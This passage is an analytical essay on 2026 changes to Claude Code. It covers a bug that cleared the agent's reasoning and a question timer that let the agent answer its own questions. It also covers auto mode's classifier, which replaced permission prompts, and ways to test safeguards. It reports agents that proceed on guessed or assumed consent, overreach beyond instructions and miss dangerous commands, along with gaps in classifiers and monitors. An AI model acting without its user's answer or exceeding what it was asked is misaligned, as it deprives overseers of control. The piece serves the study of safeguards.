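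*What Claude Code Has Changed in the Past Two Months* (2026) counts 58 releases between 21 May and 19 July 2026, with 1,084 entries in their notes. Of these entries, 687 (63%) were fixes, or about 11 a day. A listed fix is good evidence that a fault existed, but the entry rarely gives the number of people affected or the damage done. A high count may mean that the software has many faults or that its developers are diligent about finding and listing them. The notes are also incomplete, since Anthropic described at least five releases between August and October 2026 only as "Bug fixes and reliability improvements".

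### Three changes in March and April 2026

In the spring of 2026, many users complained that Claude Code had become worse at programming. Anthropic's 23 April postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), traced the complaints to three changes in the product around the model.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Days | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | 34 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
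| Old reasoning cleared after an idle hour, with a bug | 26 March | 10 April | 15 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limits added to the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | 4 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Someone using Opus 4.6 could have had one problem in early March, two from 26 March, none from 10 April and a new one from 16 April. Each change affected a different share of sessions. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not tell the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and neither its staff's use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. Willison (2026), in *24th April 2026*, pointed out at the time that the users' complaints were justified.

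Anthropic made the first change deliberately, because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. In the company's tests, the model at medium effort was slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks, so the company made medium the default and explained why in a dialog inside the program. When users complained, it added notices and a selector to make the setting easier to change. Most people still stayed on medium, so the company's choice of default largely decided the setting for everyone, even though it had announced the change.

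The third change was an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in the final response, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no problems with it. During the investigation, engineers used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt to see the effect of each (an ablation). One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

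A team that makes only a few hundred test runs will usually miss a drop of that size. If an agent's success rate falls from 70% to 67%, engineers need about 3,800 independent runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. They need fewer if both versions attempt the same tasks, because differences in difficulty then cancel out. But test runs take only time and computing, while an A/B test of the same size would have given worse code to real users.

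### The bug that appeared after an idle hour

Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history, so that the model can see why it made its earlier edits. Anthropic also keeps a processed copy of the conversation in a cache, which makes the next request cheaper. After a long break the cached copy is gone and the model has to process the whole history again. Anthropic wanted to make that first request cheaper by leaving out old reasoning. According to Anthropic, it went wrong as follows:

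1. A user left a session idle for more than an hour and then returned.
2. The harness told Anthropic's servers to keep only the latest block of reasoning and discard the rest, as intended.
3. It then repeated that instruction with every request until the program closed.
4. If the user sent a message while the agent was in the middle of using a tool, a new turn began, and the agent lost its reasoning about the current task too.
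5. The repeated clearing also meant that later requests no longer matched the cache. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

A setting meant for one request had stayed on for the rest of the session. The agent kept editing files and running commands but lost its reasons for choosing them, and users noticed repetition and odd choices of tool. The bug could in principle have affected safety, because a conclusion the model had reached by itself, such as that a "test" database was really the live one, could disappear before the next command. The user's instructions remained in the history. In its account, Anthropic does not mention any lost data.

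The bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test and employees' everyday use of the product. Two unrelated changes then hid it from the engineers looking for it. One was a server-side experiment on message queuing that ran only inside Anthropic. The other was a change to how the program displays reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

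Suppose that 5% of sessions sit idle for an hour and that the display change suppresses the bug in 90% of those. The bug then appears in one session in 200, so an engineer running ordinary sessions needs about 600 of them for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Leaving every session idle for an hour reduces that number to 29, and turning off the display change as well makes the bug appear in the first session. An experiment can make faults harder for engineers to find in the same way, and its metrics would not show this.

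Anthropic promised several remedies:

- More employees will use exactly the version that the public has.
- Every change to the system prompt will go through a broad set of evaluations for each model, along with further ablations.
- Any change that could make the agent less intelligent will get a broader set of evaluations, a "soak period" of further testing and a gradual rollout.
- Its automated code reviewer will see more of the surrounding code. When engineers gave it all the relevant repositories, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.
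- The company will explain its product decisions on a new social media account and on GitHub.

It also reset every subscriber's usage limits. The first remedy is incomplete because a server-side experiment can apply to an employee's account whichever version of the program they install. Employees would need the same flag values as customers, as well as the same software. The promise of gradual rollouts covers changes that might reduce intelligence, but not changes to safeguards or to the agent's questions. Ten weeks later, a change of the latter kind caused the next dispute.

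### Questions that answered themselves

Claude Code can stop mid-task and ask the user a multiple-choice question with the AskUserQuestion tool. Until the summer of 2026 it waited for the answer, but in version 2.1.198, released on 1 July, it waited only 60 seconds. The harness then sent the model a message that the user might be away and that it should continue using its best judgment.

Alders (2026), in *Claude Code*, gives the sequence of events:

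| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 July, 20:45 | Anthropic publishes the notes for version 2.1.198, which omit the timer |
| 2 July, 02:54 | Aleksey Nogin reports the new behaviour on GitHub, as issue 73125 |
| 2 July, 03:45 | Another user finds an undocumented variable that controls the delay |
| 2 July | Anthropic releases version 2.1.199, with 24 entries in its notes and none about the timer |
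| 3 July, 16:52 | Anthropic publishes the notes for version 2.1.200, which reverses the default |
| 4 July, 18:04 | The GitHub issue is closed |

Alders says Claude Code did most of this research after he asked it to investigate itself, and he advises readers to reproduce any finding they rely on. The main points have firmer support, because Anthropic's notes for version 2.1.200 confirm the reversal and the engineer responsible later agreed that the timer should have been in the release notes.

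The timer was easy to overlook. nocode.tech's *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK*, an opinion piece based on Alders's analysis, reports that the countdown became visible only in the last 20 seconds. If someone answered part of a question and walked away, the harness submitted the partial answer and the model guessed the rest. Someone running several agents could also miss the deadline while at the keyboard. If three agents ask questions at once and each answer takes 30 seconds, the third answer comes 30 seconds after the timer expires.

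The article's title is misleading, because permission prompts and plan approvals were exempt from the timer. An agent that guessed an answer still needed permission for any action that had required it before. But for people who had turned off permission prompts or allowed deployment commands in advance, a question such as "staging or production?" may have been the only remaining check.

Alders counted 384 thumbs-up and 143 comments on the GitHub issue. These show that many people objected, but they don't measure how often the agent guessed wrongly or how much harm the wrong guesses did. The reversal also took time to reach everyone. *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* (2026) gives a first-hand account of a session on 9 July, six days after the reversal, in which Claude Code answered its own questions three times. That session was probably still running an older version.

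### Was it an experiment?

Nobody has shown that the timer was an A/B test. The known facts fit an unannounced change to the default, which version 2.1.198 set to 60 seconds for anyone who had not chosen another value. Alders wondered whether a person had designed or reviewed the feature. The question was reasonable, since an Anthropic agent called Claude Tag now produces 65% of the Claude Code team's product engineering changes, according to *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026).

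Thariq Shihipar, the engineer who maintains the tool, responded in an online discussion of Alders's article. He wrote that the change was his and did not meet the team's standards. He said people had told him that questions were unexpectedly blocking long jobs, and that feedback on the timer inside Anthropic had been good. He accepted that the timer should have been opt-in from the start. He also said he "did not really intend AskUserQuestion to be a safety gate", though it had become one for some users. Several people replied that the process was more at fault than he was, because it had let one engineer's idea reach everyone without an entry in the release notes.

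Thariq wanted to solve a real problem. One person replied that they had left Claude running on what they hoped would be an hours-long job, and later found that it had stopped early on to ask a question. Two days after the reversal, Tsukuboshi (2026), in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*, introduced the opt-in version to Japanese developers as a way to keep work going while they were away.

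Whether the agent should guess depends on how long a wrong guess would take to undo, which a single timer for every question doesn't account for. If waiting for the user wastes two hours and a wrong guess takes three hours to undo, guessing is worthwhile as long as the agent is right more than a third of the time. If a wrong guess means spending 200 hours restoring a production database, then with the same two-hour wait the agent has to be right more than 99% of the time.

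People relied on the question as a safeguard, whether or not its designer intended it as one. Alders asks whether he now has to carry his laptop to the kitchen when he makes a sandwich. The good feedback from inside Anthropic poorly predicted how customers would react. Another reply suggested that Anthropic's own engineers are better equipped than outsiders for long unsupervised runs, in which case the company had tested the change on the people it was least likely to hurt.

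An A/B test might not have done better. If it had measured completed tasks, the version with the timer would probably have scored higher, since an agent that never waits finishes more often. A small random test would have exposed fewer people, but it could have delayed the complaint. Nogin's report quickly gathered support because others had seen the same thing. If only 1% of users had the timer, most people reading the report would have found that their own copy still waited, and might have blamed his set-up. An announced, opt-in trial would have avoided both problems.

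### After the reversal

Anthropic kept the timer as an option that users can set to 60 seconds, five minutes, ten minutes or never. The default is never. Anthropic's *Week 27 · June 29* (2026), the official summary of that week's releases, lists the reversal under "Other wins". It also announces that some background agents will now commit and push their finished code and open a draft pull request (a proposal for others to review) instead of stopping to ask. Anthropic therefore removed two questions in the same week and gave notice only of the change to background agents.

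According to nocode.tech, the undocumented variable that users had found on 2 July could still override the new setting. *askUserQuestionTimeout が効かない／効きすぎるときの見分け方* (claudehowto, 2026) describes a later complaint from a user whose settings screen showed "never" but whose questions still timed out after 200 seconds. The override may explain this, since the old variable was apparently set to 200 seconds in that user's environment, but claudehowto cautions that nobody has established the cause. Another user had chosen 60 seconds and found that questions never timed out. The settings screen can therefore mislead users about when questions will time out.

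Anthropic has since closed one route to the timer. From 9 November, when another program runs Claude Code and answers a question on the user's behalf, the harness rejects any answer that includes an undocumented timeout value.

### Skipped questions in Cursor

Users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, have reported similar trouble. In June 2026, a user of a pre-release version asked for a way to turn off the timeout, because some people want the agent to wait however long they take (*askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*).

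A second report, *AskQuestion tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay*, describes a more dangerous design. When a question timed out, the agent received the same text as when a user deliberately skips a question, so it could not tell whether the user was absent or had chosen to leave the decision to it. According to the report, agents treated the skip as consent. With Claude Code's timer, the model at least learned that nobody had answered, so a cautious model could have picked the option that was easiest to undo.

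The delay in Cursor ranged from about 44 seconds to about three hours and was unrelated to whether the computer was asleep or the user was active. A bug, a changed server setting or an experiment with different delays could produce that pattern, and the user could not tell which it was. Forum reports can show what happened in one session, but seldom why, or whether other people's sessions were different by design.

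### Smaller faults

Some faults that are harmless in themselves show how a safeguard or an experiment could fail. The notes for version 2.1.227 of Claude Code, as republished by CometixSpace, describe a fix for sessions that began with an expired login. In those sessions, the software evaluated feature flags without the user's subscription tier, so it could wrongly prompt people on the Max plan to turn on extra usage credits for the Fable model. If a company ran a test only on Max users, the same fault could give some of them the wrong version. Those users would not be a random sample, because people whose logins have expired have often been away for a while.

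Another fault created false records of consent. When a company's remote settings reached a developer's copy of Claude Code, a security dialog asked the developer to accept them. When a script runs Claude Code, there may be nobody to see the dialog. According to Anthropic's July release notes for version 2.1.207, the software had permanently recorded consent in such cases without showing the dialog. A company that relied on similar records for its experiments could include people who had never been asked.

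On 28 August, Anthropic began to require approval for remote settings that weaken the sandbox or redirect its network traffic. On 31 October, it dropped the approval prompt for settings that Team and Enterprise customers' machines fetch from Anthropic, and made the software reject any stored copy it cannot verify. Verification protects against tampering, but the developer no longer gets a chance to object to an administrator's settings. Removing the prompt is defensible where the employer owns the machine.

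Anthropic's *Changelog* for version 2.1.251, released on 28 August, describes a kill switch failure in which sessions already using auto mode stayed in it after an administrator turned it off.

The same release fixed a fault unrelated to flags. The agent's file tools checked that a path was inside the approved folder and then opened it. If, between the two steps, something replaced part of the path with a link, the tool could read or write outside that folder. Moving safeguards out of the flag system would not prevent ordinary programming errors like this one.

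Anthropic also changed when it offers to make auto mode the default. The offer now waits until the user has sent or cleared whatever they are typing, so that pressing Enter to send a message can't also accept the offer. Without that change, some people could have given up their permission prompts by accident, and a company could have mistaken those acceptances for a preference.

### What users can control

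Since 6 November 2026, users have been able to refuse feature flags but keep telemetry on by setting CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_FEATURE_FLAGS. This should keep them out of experiments that depend on those flags, but it can also change their safeguards.

In the same release, Anthropic changed what auto mode does when flags or telemetry are off and the server can't check an action. The harness used to fall back on its built-in classifier. Now it prompts the user or denies the action, unless the user sets another variable to restore the classifier. People who refuse flags therefore get a stricter agent that interrupts them more often. Before late August, turning off telemetry also made actions in the Chrome browser bypass Claude Code's permission checks and go through the browser extension's own prompts instead.

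Some people turn off feature flags without realising it. Since 26 October, Claude Code's extension for the VS Code editor has followed the editor's own telemetry setting. Someone who turned telemetry off years ago for privacy now also gets no feature flags, and may have different safeguards from a colleague who left it on.

Users can also turn off automatic updates, as Alders recommends, although he warns that this stops plugins from updating too. Staying on one version keeps the code the same but not the flags, so a user who wants the agent to stay the same has to turn off both. At the early-summer rate, a 30-day-old copy lacks about 340 fixes, some of which close security holes like the one in the file tools. One reply to Thariq proposed separate stable and beta versions, as Google offers for Chrome. People who wanted to try something like the timer could then choose the beta, and everyone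 else could keep getting security fixes.

### What administrators can control

An administrator can already prevent Claude Code from starting until it has fetched the organisation's current settings. Since 26 August, the program has also exited at startup if it can't read the administrator's settings, provided the company requires developers to sign in through the organisation. On 27 August, Anthropic added a warning for when remote settings fail to load, and on 3 November it added a similar notice to the desktop app. None of these measures protects against an incorrect setting that loads promptly.

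Developers who build their own agents on Anthropic's software can add a hook, a piece of their own code that approves or blocks each action. If a hook of one common type crashes, the action goes ahead by default. Since 3 November, developers have been able to choose to have the action blocked instead.

Two newer settings handle unattended agents in the opposite way from the timer, by treating silence as a refusal. One, added on 2 September, denies any action that would need a permission prompt when nobody is there to see it. The other, added on 6 November, does the same in ordinary terminal sessions and lets the agent continue its turn. This keeps the job from getting stuck and works well when the agent can do without the denied action, but a job that needs it will fail, and the user will find out only on returning.

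Another setting, added on 30 October, stops the agent's file-editing tools from writing outside the working folders, whatever the permission mode. It covers only those tools, so an administrator still needs a sandbox to confine shell commands.

Customers can collect some data on how often these safeguards intervene. On 15 October, Anthropic added the auto mode classifier's verdict and the current permission mode to the logs that organisations can export. On 21 October, it added a record of every action that a permission rule, the classifier, a hook or the sandbox had stopped or sent back. A company could have used that record to compare the rate of blocked actions before and after each update. Anthropic withdrew the record six days later without giving a reason in its release notes.

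None of these controls shows users which flag values their session is using, or whether those values were assigned at random. If two colleagues find that their agents behave differently, they can compare version numbers and settings files, but they can't see whether their flags differ.

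## Testing safeguards without withholding them from users

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, as Hall (2026) reported in *PSA*. A classifier now reviews most risky actions for those users, who previously had to answer permission prompts. Anthropic did not run, or at least did not publish, an A/B test on customers to support the change. Its main evidence came from paid testers who saw fake commands and from records of ordinary sessions.

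### The study with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the main study. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command did not run even if the tester clicked "approve". The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission prompts.

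The testers blocked 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how many commands only one of them blocked, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

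In this paired comparison, a person and the classifier both judged every command, so neither can have had an easier set. They agreed on 247 commands, which don't show which of them is better. The other 806 split 800 to 6. If the two were equally good, the split would have been about 403 each way, with a typical chance error of 14.

Pairing also gives a more precise estimate from the same number of testers. The classifier's lead was 75.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2.7 points. If Anthropic had assigned half of the testers to prompts and half to the classifier, the margin would have been about 4 points.

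The table also shows how far the two safeguards overlap. The human blocked 6 commands that the classifier did not, a number that could have been anywhere from 0 to 116 based on the totals alone. Adding this kind of human review to the classifier would therefore have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which makes sense only if they review them much more carefully than the testers did.

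A live test could hardly have produced these numbers. If one session in 10,000 includes a dangerous command, a live test would need about 10.5 million sessions to collect 1,053 such commands. If customers were as inattentive as the testers, 910 of those commands would have run.

### How far the result carries over

The testers were not working on their own projects. Someone in a throwaway environment may sensibly approve a deletion that they would refuse at work, so the testers' 13.6% block rate could be too low an estimate for real users. But people tend to be more careful when they know they are being evaluated, which could make the estimate too high. Real users would have to block about 6.5 times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the classifier.

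Many users had also weakened their permission prompts. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had a rule that in practice let the agent run almost any shell command without asking. Auto mode ignores such broad rules while it is on. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed. In the study, every dangerous command reached a person, so it may have overstated how well manual review works for users who have weakened their prompts.

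Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers leave it running for longer, so it had an interest in the outcome. The vendor recorded the testers' decisions, but Anthropic published the results itself and did not say in its article how many different commands it had used. That number matters because a classifier usually classifies the same command the same way. If there were only ten commands and the classifier let one of them through nearly every time, its 11% miss rate would be based on one failure in ten, which has a 95% confidence interval of under 1% to about 45%.

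In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary on Anthropic's article, Willison (2026) accepts that the classifier is better than asking people to approve everything, but points out that it still missed 11% of the commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads.

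The study could not measure false alarms, because it scored only dangerous commands. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop looks like fatigue, though the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been hasty from the start.

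People did much better in an independent study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 113 US residents from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Of the agent's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions. In a second group, a model approved 8 routine actions by itself and passed the other 10 to the user, including all 7 that overreached. This group blocked 53.9% of the 7, so there was no sign that fewer prompts made people more careful.

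The gap between 59.6% and 13.6% probably has several causes. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, there were only 18 of them, and more than a third deserved a second look. Testers in Anthropic's study had to find one dangerous command among routine ones. The actions also differed. In Yan's study, 88% of participants allowed a call to the airport, which few people would consider dangerous. Still, the 13.6% figure applies to one kind of prompt and is not a fixed limit on human attention. Anthropic compared its classifier with its existing prompts, and a better prompt might have narrowed the difference between them.

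Yan's third group wrote rules in advance for actions such as spending money or deleting things. They chose "ask me" for 81% of the rules, then approved most of the agent's requests, and blocked only about 40% of the seven actions. Some of this group were recruited later, without random assignment. A company could easily have shipped user-written rules because they sound safer than case-by-case prompts. Yan found their weakness in a simulation that involved no real accounts.

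An average can also hide the users whom a change would make worse off. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* called the classifier "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every action carefully. The classifier had missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could be about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly counted the user as having agreed to it.

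Developers who consider themselves careful reviewers may be less careful than they think. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Those who inspected the changes line by line were more careful about destructive commands.

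### Real sessions, without random assignment

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

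This evidence involves real projects and real damage, which the testers' study lacked. But people chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have differed from the rest in several ways:

- They may have kept manual approval for riskier work. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that permission decisions depend on the risk of the action, the environment and the user's familiarity with the agent. When auto mode launched, Anthropic recommended using it in isolated environments, where there is less to damage.
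- They may have been more experienced. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an earlier analysis by Anthropic in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often, but also interrupted the agent more often.
- They may have been less careful by temperament. Wu and colleagues found that the autonomy people give an agent varies far more from one developer to another than from one activity to another. Developers who gave more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review.
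- They may have had different plans and models. Auto mode reached the Pro plan only in the week of 18 May, according to Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026), which was partway through the period of the comparison. It also worked only with certain models.

Such differences could produce the whole gap. Suppose serious harm occurs in 10% of flagged sessions that touch production systems and in 1% of the others, whichever mode the user chose. If 59% of the manual sessions and 16% of the auto mode sessions touched production, the harm rates would be 6.3% for manual and 2.4% for auto mode. That difference in production use would be large but not absurd. Differences in temperament would have the opposite effect, making auto mode look worse than it is.

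The figures are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If Anthropic's systems flagged auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones, a session in auto mode would be more likely to involve serious harm, despite the lower percentage.

Anthropic could improve the comparison by following the same people before and after the default changed on 14 August. That would remove the effect of fixed differences between users, although a new model released in the same weeks could still distort the result. The current comparison adds a little support to the testers' study but would be weak evidence alone.

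Outside teams have also attacked auto mode, with varying results. One set of prompt-injection tests produced no successful attacks. *Measuring the Permission Gate* used deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a miss rate well above Anthropic's own figure.

### From Claude Code to other apps

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It promised to e-mail the administrators of Enterprise customers before changing their default. It also acknowledged that the data in its August article were specific to Claude Code.

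The evidence for the other apps is therefore thinner. Their users include many non-developers, and the agents' actions include sending messages and spending money as well as running commands. Yan's participants, who were closer to this population, blocked more than half of the agent's overreach, so the classifier may have a higher standard to beat. Anthropic has kept some prompts in at least one app. Its *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* says that the agent still asks before certain costly or irreversible actions, such as making a purchase or sharing personal data.

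### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the classifier could run alongside the permission prompts and record what it would have blocked, while users kept approving or refusing as before. The company would get the same kind of table as in the testers' study, but with data from people working on their own projects.

The table would not show whether the user or the classifier was right, so reviewers would have to check the disagreements. Users reject about 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts. If the classifier would block 0.4%, a million prompts would yield at most 34,000 disagreements. Many of these would involve harmless commands, since people also refuse a command because they have changed their minds. Reviewers should also check a random sample of the agreements, because both safeguards can miss the same danger, as they did with 110 commands in the testers' study.

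When the safeguards disagree, a shadow test can't show what would have happened under the one being tested. If the user approves a command that the classifier would have blocked, the command runs, so the company doesn't learn whether the agent would have found a safer route after a block or whether the user would have overruled the classifier. The test also can't show how users behave when they no longer get approval prompts.

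Users are no worse off than they were before the test. However, the company has to decide what to do when the shadow classifier recognises that someone has just approved the deletion of a production database. Warning the user would spoil one observation, and it is hard to see why a company would stay silent to avoid that.

A shadow test has to run before auto mode becomes the default. While users are still answering permission prompts, Anthropic can run the classifier silently and compare its decisions with theirs. It can't do the reverse in auto mode sessions, because a person has to see a prompt to answer it, so those sessions provide no human decisions for comparison.

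### Replaying recorded sessions

A company can also test a new safeguard on recorded commands. In March, Anthropic replayed 10,000 of its employees' tool calls through the two-stage classifier. The first stage gave a quick yes-or-no answer and leaned towards blocking, and the slower second stage reasoned about whatever the first had flagged. Anthropic used the 52 real cases of overstepping to measure how often the classifier missed it.

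| | Harmless actions blocked | Overstepping actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Adding the second stage greatly reduced false alarms but missed more of the dangerous actions. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, using the first stage alone would cause about 7,800 more false alarms for each extra dangerous action it stopped. Anthropic could examine this trade-off using recordings, without exposing customers to the stricter version's extra false alarms or the looser version's extra missed actions.

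With the classifier's false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 reviewed actions has a 10% chance of at least one block even if every action is harmless. False alarms alone could therefore explain why about 10% of sessions at Gusto, an Anthropic customer, included a block, if those sessions were about that long. Anthropic presented the Gusto figure as evidence that the classifier was useful.

Recordings contain few dangerous commands, so companies must add invented ones. OpenAI replayed a sample of its staff's sessions from March 2026 through Auto-review, the equivalent safeguard in its coding agent Codex. Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests to go outside the sandbox. Comparing this with what users had approved shows that the safeguard would rarely get in the way, but it is weak evidence of safety because users approve nearly everything. OpenAI therefore tested for danger on synthetic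 cases, whose realism depends on the people or models that write them.

Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* recommends fixing the test cases in advance and running every version of an agent on them. In its example, a bank's customer-support agent had to resist people who claimed authority they had not proved. Microsoft compared a more strongly worded prompt with a separate classifier on 120 new cases. Both eliminated the violations, so a test that counted only violations would have rated them equal. But with the stronger prompt, the agent mishandled 47% of legitimate requests, compared with 27% for both the classifier and the original agent.

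A recording is reliable only up to the first point where the new safeguard makes a different decision. After a block, a live agent would try something else, and the recording can't show what. The company can let an agent continue from that point in a copy of the project, but then has to guess how the user would have replied. Recordings also go out of date when a new model starts proposing different commands.

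### Opt-in test groups

Auto mode began as an opt-in research preview in March 2026, first for the Team plan. People who opt in use the safeguard on real work for as long as they like, so they can find faults that prepared tasks would not reveal. They also know that they have it, unlike the Claude Code users whose questions began to be answered automatically in July without warning.

However, volunteers are not typical users, so comparing them with everyone else has the same weakness as comparing the flagged sessions. One remedy is to recruit people willing to use either version and assign them at random. This makes the comparison fair, although the result applies only to people like them. Detecting a doubling in the incident rate from one per 10,000 sessions takes 472,000 sessions in total. About 9,400 volunteers with 50 sessions each could provide these in a month, but the test would need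 more volunteers if incidents cluster among a few users.

A company can also invite a random group of users to turn on a new safeguard and leave the choice to them. Suppose 30% of the invited users turn it on, compared with 10% of the others, who find it themselves. If the invited group has 0.2 fewer incidents per 10,000 sessions, and the invitation affects safety only by making people switch, the safeguard prevents about 1 incident per 10,000 sessions among those who switched because of the invitation (0.2 divided by the 20-point difference in use). Nobody loses a protection or gets a version they did not choose. But the difference between the groups is only a fifth of the safeguard's effect, so the test needs about 25 times as many sessions as one that assigns the safeguard directly, which rules it out for all but the largest companies.

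A small group of recruits may be enough to test how people respond to an agent. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with Claude Code, which favoured an option that the researchers had assigned at random. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time. A similar trial could test whether an agent's own explanation of a command makes people more likely to approve it. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations from the input to auto mode's classifier so that the agent could not persuade it to approve something.

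Recruits can't replace long-term users, because few people will work in a test environment for six months. But they could work on copies of their own projects, which would answer the main objection to the study of 1,053 testers. Hiding the study's true purpose from them raises the ethical question of whether their consent is enough.

### Staged rollouts with stopping rules

Before a staged rollout begins, the company should decide what result would make it stop. AWS recommends returning automatically to an earlier version when a quality metric crosses a threshold, aiming to do so in under five minutes, and rehearsing the process every quarter. The agent should return to a version the team has designated as sound, because the previous version may have been in use for only an hour.

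While a rollout is small, its stopping rule protects users only from large problems. Suppose a company has a million sessions a day and gives the new safeguard to 5% of them. If it normally has one incident per 10,000 sessions, it should expect five a day in the rollout group. If the new safeguard triples the rate, the 15 incidents will stand out on the first day. If it raises the rate by half, there will be seven or eight, which could easily happen by chance at the normal rate.

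How the company picks the early group determines what it can learn. Anthropic rolled out auto mode by plan, so differences between the early and late groups could be due to the customers rather than the safeguard. It also changed the default for three plans on the same day. If it had switched a random half of those users on 14 August and the rest two weeks later, it could have fairly compared manual prompts with auto mode on real projects.

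The delay would have left half of the users with the prompts for two more weeks, when Anthropic had good reason to think the prompts were worse. But those users had already had them for months, and companies often stagger changes for technical reasons anyway. When a company can't switch everybody at once, choosing the order at random adds no further delay on average.

### Randomizing only an extra safeguard

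The last design gives everyone the same fixed protections, such as a sandbox and a ban on sending secrets outside the company, and randomizes only something added on top of them. Some products already have this structure. OpenAI's *running codex safely* describes a sandbox that limits what Codex can do and an Auto-review that handles only requests to go beyond those limits. In Auto mode, the classifier is meant never to approve certain actions, including sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks.

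Anthropic has added a check to auto mode for commands that could discard a user's work. Before such a command runs, the classifier now sees which files have changes that the user has not yet committed to the project's history. Anthropic could have given this check to a random half of users while everyone kept the rest of auto mode. If one session in 10,000 ended in the loss of uncommitted changes and the check prevented half of these losses, a test with about 471,000 sessions per arm would have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. The control group would suffer about 24 losses that the check could have prevented, but it would have the same protection as before the test.

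With this design, a company can measure how an extra safeguard affects real losses, including any caused by people becoming careless because they trust it. The company can't measure the value of the fixed part, because every user has it. An extra safeguard may also look useless only because the fixed part already stops the same commands.

The design suits extra safeguards whose benefit is still in doubt after replays, such as a second confirmation that might prevent file loss or might only teach people to click faster. The test should have an end date, after which everyone, including the control group, gets the safeguard if it helped.

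### What still needs a randomized test on real users

For a typical developer, the choice between Claude Code's old prompts and auto mode can probably be made without an A/B test. The testers let through 910 dangerous commands and the classifier let through 116, so an agent in auto mode would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands to do as much harm. If real users blocked 60%, as Yan's participants did, it would still have to attempt more than three and a half times as many. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. Even if they also run 25% more commands, that increase is far too small to cancel auto mode's advantage.

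Smaller differences are harder to settle this way. If one classifier misses 11% of dangerous commands in a replay and another misses 10%, the second could still lead to more lost files if it annoys people and they turn it off. A replay can't measure that, and volunteers may be more patient than other users. Randomly assigning users to one or the other would compare two adequate safeguards, which is the easiest kind of experiment to defend.

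Measuring gradual changes in behaviour also requires real users. Over several months, people in auto mode may stop reading what the agent does, give it vaguer instructions or connect it to systems they used to protect. Salerno and colleagues found that people adjust how closely they watch an agent according to trust and time pressure, and a session with a paid tester is too short for such habits to form. Comparing people before and after the switch would not separate these habits from the effects of new models and features. A company could measure the habits by choosing at random who gets a new safeguard first, but only until the later group gets it too, so a two-week wait would only show what happens in the first two weeks. Measuring changes over six months would require keeping a group on the old safeguard for that long, withholding from them what the company believes to be better protection.

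## The ethical arguments over experimenting without consent

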